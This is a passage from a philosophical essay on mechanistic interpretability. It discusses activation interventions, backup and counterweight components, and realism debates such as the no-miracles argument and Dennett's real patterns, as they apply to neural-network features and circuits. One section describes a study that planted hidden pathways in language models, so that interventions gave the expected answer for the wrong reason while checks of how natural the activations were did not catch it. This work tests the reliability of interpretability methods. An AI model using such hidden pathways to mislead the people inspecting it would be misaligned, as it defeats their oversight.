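from the centre, or about 41% too far out. Both numbers are normal, but the combination never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of intervention also move real networks' activations away from their natural range.

This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is a serious problem if the unnatural state activates a pathway the network never normally uses, because the intervention may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

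On one of their tasks, choosing between "he" and "she", they trained an automatic search to find where a model stores gender. The most detectable kinds of planted pathway supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the search's successes. Measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones did not expose these cases. The misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine interventions were.

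It is less clear how often this happens in models that nobody has tampered with. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes in one test of subject–verb agreement did, but the researchers had deliberately kept the search away from where the real signal was most likely to be. Checking for out-of-range neurons also often misses pathways where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

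The same worry applies to the bracket models, since they had not learned to work with perfectly even attention. Li and colleagues also found the reversal when they used average attention patterns, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one artificial state, though an average pattern may be unnatural too.

Backup components can cause the opposite problem by making an important part look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Three heads normally write the correct name, and with them intact the model favours it by 2.57 logits. Ablating all three changes this by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that philosophers have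 long had trouble with cases like this, where removing a cause makes little difference because another takes over.

Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part if researchers study each part only in the intact network. To tell them apart, they ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and compare the effects. This method ranked the known backups above other heads 94% of the time, versus 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

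Neuroscientists have used the same strategy. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced one half of a brain region, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either half could evidently maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

What looks like a backup taking over may instead be a part that was active all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied language models judging whether statements are true. They varied the strength of the main internal signal, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed

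contribution = b + γλ,

where b and γ are fixed numbers for each component. In 52 cases γ was negative, so the component pushed harder against the right answer as the main signal grew. Ahmad and colleagues call these components *counterweights*. When an ablation removes the main signal, a counterweight stops opposing it, and the network appears to repair itself.

A counterweight could also explain how a head can reliably indicate a rule and still weaken it, because it would oppose the nesting rule most in models with a strong signal for that rule. Li and colleagues did not test whether sign-matching heads are counterweights. One test would be to gradually weaken a model's information about depth. If the heads are counterweights, their opposition should shrink in proportion.

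### Evidence from inputs and from interventions

Predictions about new inputs test a network in states it reaches without intervention, while its backup and counteracting components work normally. They can support the claim that a model follows the nesting rule even when nobody knows which parts apply it, but they can't distinguish those parts from others that training tends to produce alongside them.

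Interventions can make that separation in a single model for the states and inputs researchers test, but they don't establish that a part will have the same role on another kind of input. In the bracket models, the attention patterns were evidence about which rule a model had learned, but the ablations were evidence against the further claim that sign-matching heads apply it.

A more demanding test would combine the two by having researchers predict how an intervention will change a network's outputs on a new kind of input. Li and colleagues found the reversal by running the ablations, so any explanation devised since then has only accommodated it. The counterweight explanation would be much better supported if it correctly predicted how much halving the depth signal reduces the heads' opposition in models that nobody had yet ablated.

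## Does predictive success show that the posited features and circuits are real?

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least approximately true. This *no-miracles argument* is the best-known defence of *scientific realism*, the view that successful theories are right even about things nobody can see, such as electrons. The same reasoning is appealing when a hypothesis about a neural network correctly predicts an error that nobody had noticed. It seems very unlikely that the hypothesis would have got this right if the circuit it describes didn't exist.

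The argument is an inference to the best explanation, which people also use in everyday life. Bas van Fraassen, a leading critic of realism, gives the example of someone who hears scratching in the wall, finds cheese missing and infers that a mouse has moved in. We could check that inference by catching the mouse, but for things we could never observe, van Fraassen recommends believing only that a theory is *empirically adequate*, which means that everything observable happens as if the theory were true. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, replies that saying things happen as if a theory were true explains nothing. For example, we can explain wet streets by saying that it rained, but not by saying that "it is as if it had rained".

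Van Fraassen also offers selection as a rival explanation of success. Scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones succeed. Lyons, in *Scientific Realism*, credits Musgrave with two replies. The first is that selection explains why we have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. Jarrett Leplin compared this to Wimbledon, where the qualifying rounds explain why all the finalists are good but not what makes each of them good. The second is that selection on past results doesn't explain why a theory later makes correct predictions of a new kind.

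For this reason, Musgrave restricts the argument to novel success, meaning success with facts that nobody used to build the theory. Suppose a scientist assumes that P is a linear function of Q. She measures P as 3 when Q is 0 and as 10 when Q is 1, and derives P = 7Q + 3. The formula is bound to fit those two measurements, even if the real relationship is a curve. If it also gives the right value when Q is 5, that success needs explaining. Leplin restricts the argument similarly, using his stricter conditions of independence and uniqueness.

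Selection explains much of the success of circuits on familiar data. Gao and colleagues searched for circuits that performed well on their task prompts, so it is unsurprising that the circuits they kept did so. But the circuit for closing lists also implied that the whole model would make errors on long nested lists, and it did. The circuit wasn't selected for that implication, and selection doesn't explain why the whole model made those errors.

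### The base-rate objection

Howson (2013) argues in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument* that the argument commits the base-rate fallacy. If a disease is rare enough, most people who test positive for it don't have it, even when the test is good. Similarly, if true hypotheses are rare enough, most hypotheses that pass a test are false.

Suppose that 1% of proposed hypotheses are true, that true ones always pass a test, and that false ones pass 5% of the time. The table shows how 10,000 hypotheses fare in a series of independent tests.

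| Tests passed | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 80% |
| 3 | 100 | 1 | 99% |

After a single success, a hypothesis is still much more likely to be false than true. A second success reverses this if the two tests are independent, but it helps less if they are similar. For example, if half of the false hypotheses that passed the first test also pass the second, only 29% of the hypotheses that pass both are true.

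The starting share matters so much that a sceptic can always resist the argument by assuming a lower one. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, works out how high it has to be. Write h for the probability of a hypothesis before the test, and assume again that true hypotheses always pass. One success then makes the hypothesis more likely true than false only if

P(pass | false) < h / (1 − h).

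Sprenger, who is concerned with empirical adequacy rather than truth, suggests that inadequate theories might succeed about a quarter of the time, because models like Newtonian mechanics are very useful despite being wrong. In that case, h has to be above 20%. Someone who starts at 5% will be convinced only if false theories hardly ever succeed, and the two sides disagree about whether that is true.

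Realists have several replies. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, points out that the objection treats a theory as a random draw from a population of theories, like a patient picked at random for screening. The no-miracles argument doesn't allow this assumption. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) adds that realists defend only well-established theories, so the objection doesn't apply to their argument. Both replies are fair, but realists still need a reason to think truth is common among the theories in question.

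Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann propose a way to find out, which is to look at how often theories in a field succeed. Suppose again that true hypotheses always pass and false ones pass 5% of the time, but that 30% of all the hypotheses in a field pass. So many successes would be very unlikely if nearly all the hypotheses were false. The share of true ones must be about

(0.30 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.26,

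and a hypothesis from this field that passes the test has a probability of 0.26/0.30, or about 88%. A single success can therefore be strong evidence in a field with a good record.

Applying this method to interpretability requires knowing how many hypotheses researchers tested and rejected, which they seldom report. Bugaud is an exception and reports testing 15 hypotheses and rejecting 13. If false hypotheses pass 5% of the time, the same calculation gives each of the two survivors a probability of about 66%, before considering any other evidence. But if false hypotheses pass 13% of the time, we would expect about two survivors even if all 15 were false. The estimate depends heavily on this pass rate, and 15 is a small sample.

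Henderson's point about random draws also raises a problem for interpretability. Researchers often find a circuit or an alignment map by searching a huge number of candidates for the best fit. This search is not random, but it selects for good performance on tests like the ones it uses, and false hypotheses may perform well on those tests too.

### False theories that predicted well

In 1981, Larry Laudan attacked the no-miracles argument with historical examples. He thought that for every highly successful past theory that posited things we still believe exist, one could find half a dozen successful theories that posited things we now believe don't. Physicists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric and light by waves in an ether, but neither caloric nor the ether exists. The *pessimistic induction* is the argument that, since so many successful theories have turned out to be false,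 today's probably will too.

Magnus and Callender argue in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* that both arguments commit the base rate fallacy, and the table above shows why. After one test, 495 of the 595 surviving hypotheses are false. A historian could compile a long list of successful false theories from this field, even though the test eliminates 95% of false theories. To know how well success indicates truth, the historian would also have to count the false theories that failed.

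Ludwig Fahrbach has another reply, which Sprenger builds into a more favourable version of the no-miracles argument. At least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950, and the main theories have been stable since then. Most of the upheavals came during the first 5% of the work. Interpretability has no such record, so it can't yet use this reply. In 2023, two teams published accounts of networks that combine permutations, and by 2024 other researchers had revised both.

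Musgrave objected that few, if any, of the theories on Laudan's list had made successful novel predictions. Lyons responded by compiling a list of false theories that had. His argument is deductive rather than inductive. If novel success would be a miracle for a false theory, we should find no false theories that have it. We do find them, so the premise is wrong.

*Selective realists* respond that only some parts of a theory are responsible for its predictions, and that only those parts need to be true. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, puts a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe but correctly predicts when the outer planets will seem to move backwards. Musgrave explains that in Ptolemy's theory each of these planets travels around a small circle once a year, which is the time the Earth takes to go around the Sun. The theory is therefore right about how the Earth, the Sun and these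 planets move relative to one another, and Copernicus kept that part. Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, defends a related view called structural realism, which accepts a theory's mathematical structure but not its account of what things are made of. Fresnel's equations for light, for instance, remained in use after physicists abandoned the ether.

Neptune is a harder case. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the unseen planet's position using Newton's law of gravitation and the assumption that its orbit was about twice as wide as that of Uranus. He took this assumption from the Titius–Bode law, a numerical pattern that fits the nearer planets. Neptune's orbit is only about 1.6 times as wide, but he also overestimated the planet's mass, which compensated for much of this error, and astronomers found Neptune close to the predicted place. A selective realist can credit Newton's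 law with the success and call the wrong distance harmless, although Le Verrier used both in his calculation.

Kepler's theory of the planets, an example Lyons favours, is harder still for a selective realist. Kepler believed that the Sun sends out a force that pushes the planets along their orbits. He predicted that the Sun spins, that it spins in the same direction as the planets travel, and that it turns faster than any planet completes an orbit. All of this is correct, but there is no such force. The directions match because the Sun and planets formed from one rotating cloud of gas and dust. Kepler derived his predictions from the false part of his theory, so a selective realist can't set that part aside. He was right that the two motions are connected but mistook a common cause for a direct one. Someone who saw sign-matching heads in models that follow the nesting rule for brackets could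 make the same mistake.

Many realists claim only that successful theories are *approximately* true. Lyons doubts that approximate truth explains much, because a small error can ruin a theory's predictions. If we raised the electron's charge in current physics by one part in a billion, the new theory would be extremely close to the old one but would imply that ordinary matter repels itself. Simplified neural networks can fail in a similar way. Friedman and colleagues' reduced bracket model, for example, failed on new arrangements of brackets.

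Interpretability researchers can apply selective realism by asking which claims a prediction needed. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking, the loss of generalisation on too little data. Their success supports their claim about circuit efficiency but not the trigonometric account, which the prediction didn't need. They also made the unrealistic assumption that the two circuits are separate. Like Le Verrier's distance for Neptune, this was a false assumption used to derive a correct prediction.

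Critics complain that selective realists decide which parts of an old theory were responsible for its success only after learning which parts survived. Researchers who study neural networks can test this without waiting by replacing one claim in a hypothesis with another and seeing whether the prediction changes, as Varma and colleagues did when they simulated both circuits with lookup tables.

### Using a thing to produce effects

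Ian Hacking proposed a different test of reality in 1983. In one experiment, physicists changed the electric charge on a tiny ball of niobium by spraying it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that if we can spray something, it is real. On this view, called *entity realism*, we can be confident that electrons exist because we use them to change other things, even if our theories about them turn out to be wrong.

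Hacking argued that electrons are real because experimenters use them to produce effects. Interpretability researchers also use the things they posit in this way. Gao and colleagues, for example, changed which closing quotation mark a dense model produced by manipulating its signal for quote type. By Hacking's standard, that signal is real too.

However, almost any large enough change to a network's activations will alter its output somehow. The niobium experiment was impressive because the physicists knew which change in charge to expect from each particle. An intervention on a network is comparable only if the hypothesis specifies the effect in advance and rival hypotheses imply a different one.

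Musgrave's objection to entity realism is more general. Someone who believes in hobgoblins but has no beliefs about what they are like or what they do believes next to nothing, and such a belief can't explain anything. The objection matters for sign-matching heads. They are real in Hacking's sense, because disrupting attention in the models that have them changes the answers, but this doesn't settle what role they play. Disputes about features and circuits are nearly always about such roles.

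### Two arguments about networks

Philosophers have used the no-miracles argument to support two inferences that are easy to confuse. They have inferred from a network's success that the network represents the world accurately, and from the success of a researcher's hypothesis about a network that the hypothesis describes the network accurately.

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, is a good case for the first argument. Its predictions are often nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements, even for proteins it was not trained on. This would be very surprising if nothing inside the model corresponded to how proteins fold.

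A representation has to be *about* something, and philosophers disagree over whether anything inside a neural network is. *Explaining AI’s successes* (2026) avoids this dispute by arguing only for "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were also about something. Its example is GraphCast, a weather-forecasting system. The paper presents its argument as a weaker and therefore more plausible version of an earlier one by the same philosophers. The conclusion is weak enough that even some anti-realists could accept it, but this also makes it less informative.

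Neither version identifies *what* a network represents. Vafa and colleagues' transformer could hardly have predicted orbits so well if nothing in it corresponded to the planets' motion. But fitted ellipses also represent that motion accurately, and they could explain the network's success as well as Newton's law could. The success is evidence that the network represents one or the other, and a researcher has to look inside it to find out which.

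Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept the first argument and build the second on top of it. They assume that a network that generalises well contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the *ur-explanation*. It consists of the computations that the network really performs on its learned representations. A researcher who proposes an explanation can't compare it directly with the ur-explanation, but can test two things:

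- whether the proposed explanation successfully predicts the relevant information in the activations at every layer
- whether interventions confirm that those activations are representations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation could pass both tests without roughly matching the ur-explanation only by a remarkable coincidence. Passing them is a much stricter standard than getting the outputs right. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer, whereas *behavioural faithfulness* concerns only outputs. They say the trigonometric account of modular addition might be explanatorily faithful, but admit that other explanations match the activations less well. They also concede that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to show that an explanation roughly matches the ur-explanation.

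One of the two arguments can hold when the other fails. Gao and colleagues' account of the circuit that averages brackets correctly predicted mistakes the network would make. Those mistakes were therefore evidence for the account, and an accurate account of a network may describe something that misrepresents the world.

The second argument depends on its claim that a wrong explanation would be unlikely to pass, which earlier results give reason to doubt. Méloux and colleagues' 159 mappings for one tiny network all passed interchange interventions, and Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough alignment map can make even a wrong algorithm pass. When the search is this flexible, we should not be surprised if a wrong explanation passes. These results also make it hard to accept Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that each network has a unique ur-explanation.

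A second weakness is that their definition of explanatory faithfulness applies to a particular distribution of inputs, so an explanation could match every layer on the researcher's prompts and still be wrong on other kinds of text. Predictions about new inputs would strengthen the argument considerably because they can expose a spurious match, as tests on new names did for Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps.

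### What can be real about a feature?

Realists and anti-realists usually argue about things that are hidden. Nothing in a network is hidden in this way, because a researcher with the weights can calculate every activation on any input, to any precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them.

If a proposed feature is a direction in activation space, that direction exists, and anyone can measure how far the activations extend along it. But infinitely many other directions also exist, including random ones, so calling a feature real has to mean more than that its direction exists.

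Calling a feature real could mean that its direction represents something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to make the model misrepresent the property by changing the activations. The quote type classifier in the string-closing circuit would satisfy these conditions if its sign differed between single and double quotes, if the model closed strings less accurately without it, and if reversing its sign made the model output the wrong closing quote. A random direction might satisfy the first condition by chance but would probably fail the other two.

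All three are factual claims that researchers can test without inferring anything unobservable, which removes van Fraassen's main reason for caution. A physical theory that gets everything observable right might still be wrong about electrons. But in a neural network, what can be observed includes every activation and the result of every intervention, so a hypothesis that got all of these right would have very little left to be wrong about.

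In practice, researchers test only a tiny share of inputs and interventions, so they can easily be wrong. A neuron labeled "doctor" may satisfy the three conditions on the sentences tested even though the correct label is "male". Someone who calls the feature real is therefore also predicting how the neuron will behave on sentences that nobody has tried.

Even with all the data, researchers could disagree about which features a network has. Gao and colleagues describe quote type as one feature, given by the sign of a single neuron's activation. Another researcher might describe the same activations as two features, one for each kind of quote. Both descriptions could be correct about every activation and differ only on whether to count one feature or two. It isn't obvious that there is a fact about which is right.

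### Instrumentalism and real patterns

Instrumentalists would say the question doesn't matter as long as the description predicts well. Li and colleagues take this position about the attention heads in their bracket models. They point out that other sciences also rely on correlations. For example, geneticists have linked red hair to how well painkillers work, though nobody thinks the hair colour itself changes the drug's effect.

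Li and colleagues seem to be instrumentalists about the attention heads but closer to realists about the algorithm. They describe the attention patterns as traces that an algorithm has left, and they use the traces to guess which algorithm the model is executing. A strict instrumentalist would regard the algorithm, too, as only a useful fiction.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a position between realism and instrumentalism in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns". His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are either on or off. A short rule determines which squares will be on at the next step. The rule and every square can be inspected, as can a network's weights. But people who know the game also talk about *gliders*, groups of five squares that appear to travel diagonally across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rule, yet someone who tracks them can predict much of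 what will happen with far less work than applying the rule to every square.

According to Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list. The description may contain errors, but the corrections count toward its length. Suppose a network gives 10,000 yes-or-no answers, half of them yes, in no obvious order, so that listing them takes 10,000 bits. The table compares two invented hypotheses about the network.

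| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Answers it gets right | Bits to correct its errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 500 | 99% | About 810 | About 1,310 |
| Rough | 200 | 90% | About 4,690 | About 4,890 |

Both descriptions are much shorter than the list, so both describe real patterns. Dennett accepts that two people may see different patterns in the same data and choose different balances between simplicity and accuracy, without either being wrong. The same could be true of the one-feature and two-feature descriptions of quote type.

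This standard still excludes many explanations. The tiny XOR network has only four possible inputs, so listing its outputs takes four bits, and no account in terms of logic gates is shorter. The thousands of interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found therefore don't compress its outputs, which may be part of the reason so many fit equally well. Novel predictions also matter, because if a researcher settled on the detailed hypothesis after seeing 1,000 answers and it is just as accurate on the other 9,000, the saving on those 9,000 can't come from having fitted them.

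The main difficulty is that a description's length depends on the language. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" for anyone who has the word "grue". Researchers must therefore choose a vocabulary before comparing hypotheses, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts its audience already has. In Dennett's defence, a change of vocabulary can shorten only some descriptions, and "grue" would stop being useful on the first date that its predictions differed from those of "green".

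On Dennett's view, the nesting rule is real in any bracket model if it compresses the model's answers, including its answers to new strings, regardless of which heads apply the rule.

A real pattern can also have limits. When two gliders collide, tracking gliders is no longer enough to predict what happens next, and a player has to go back to the rule for single squares. The three-step account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names seems to describe a pattern of this kind, which reaches its limit in sentences that repeat both names.
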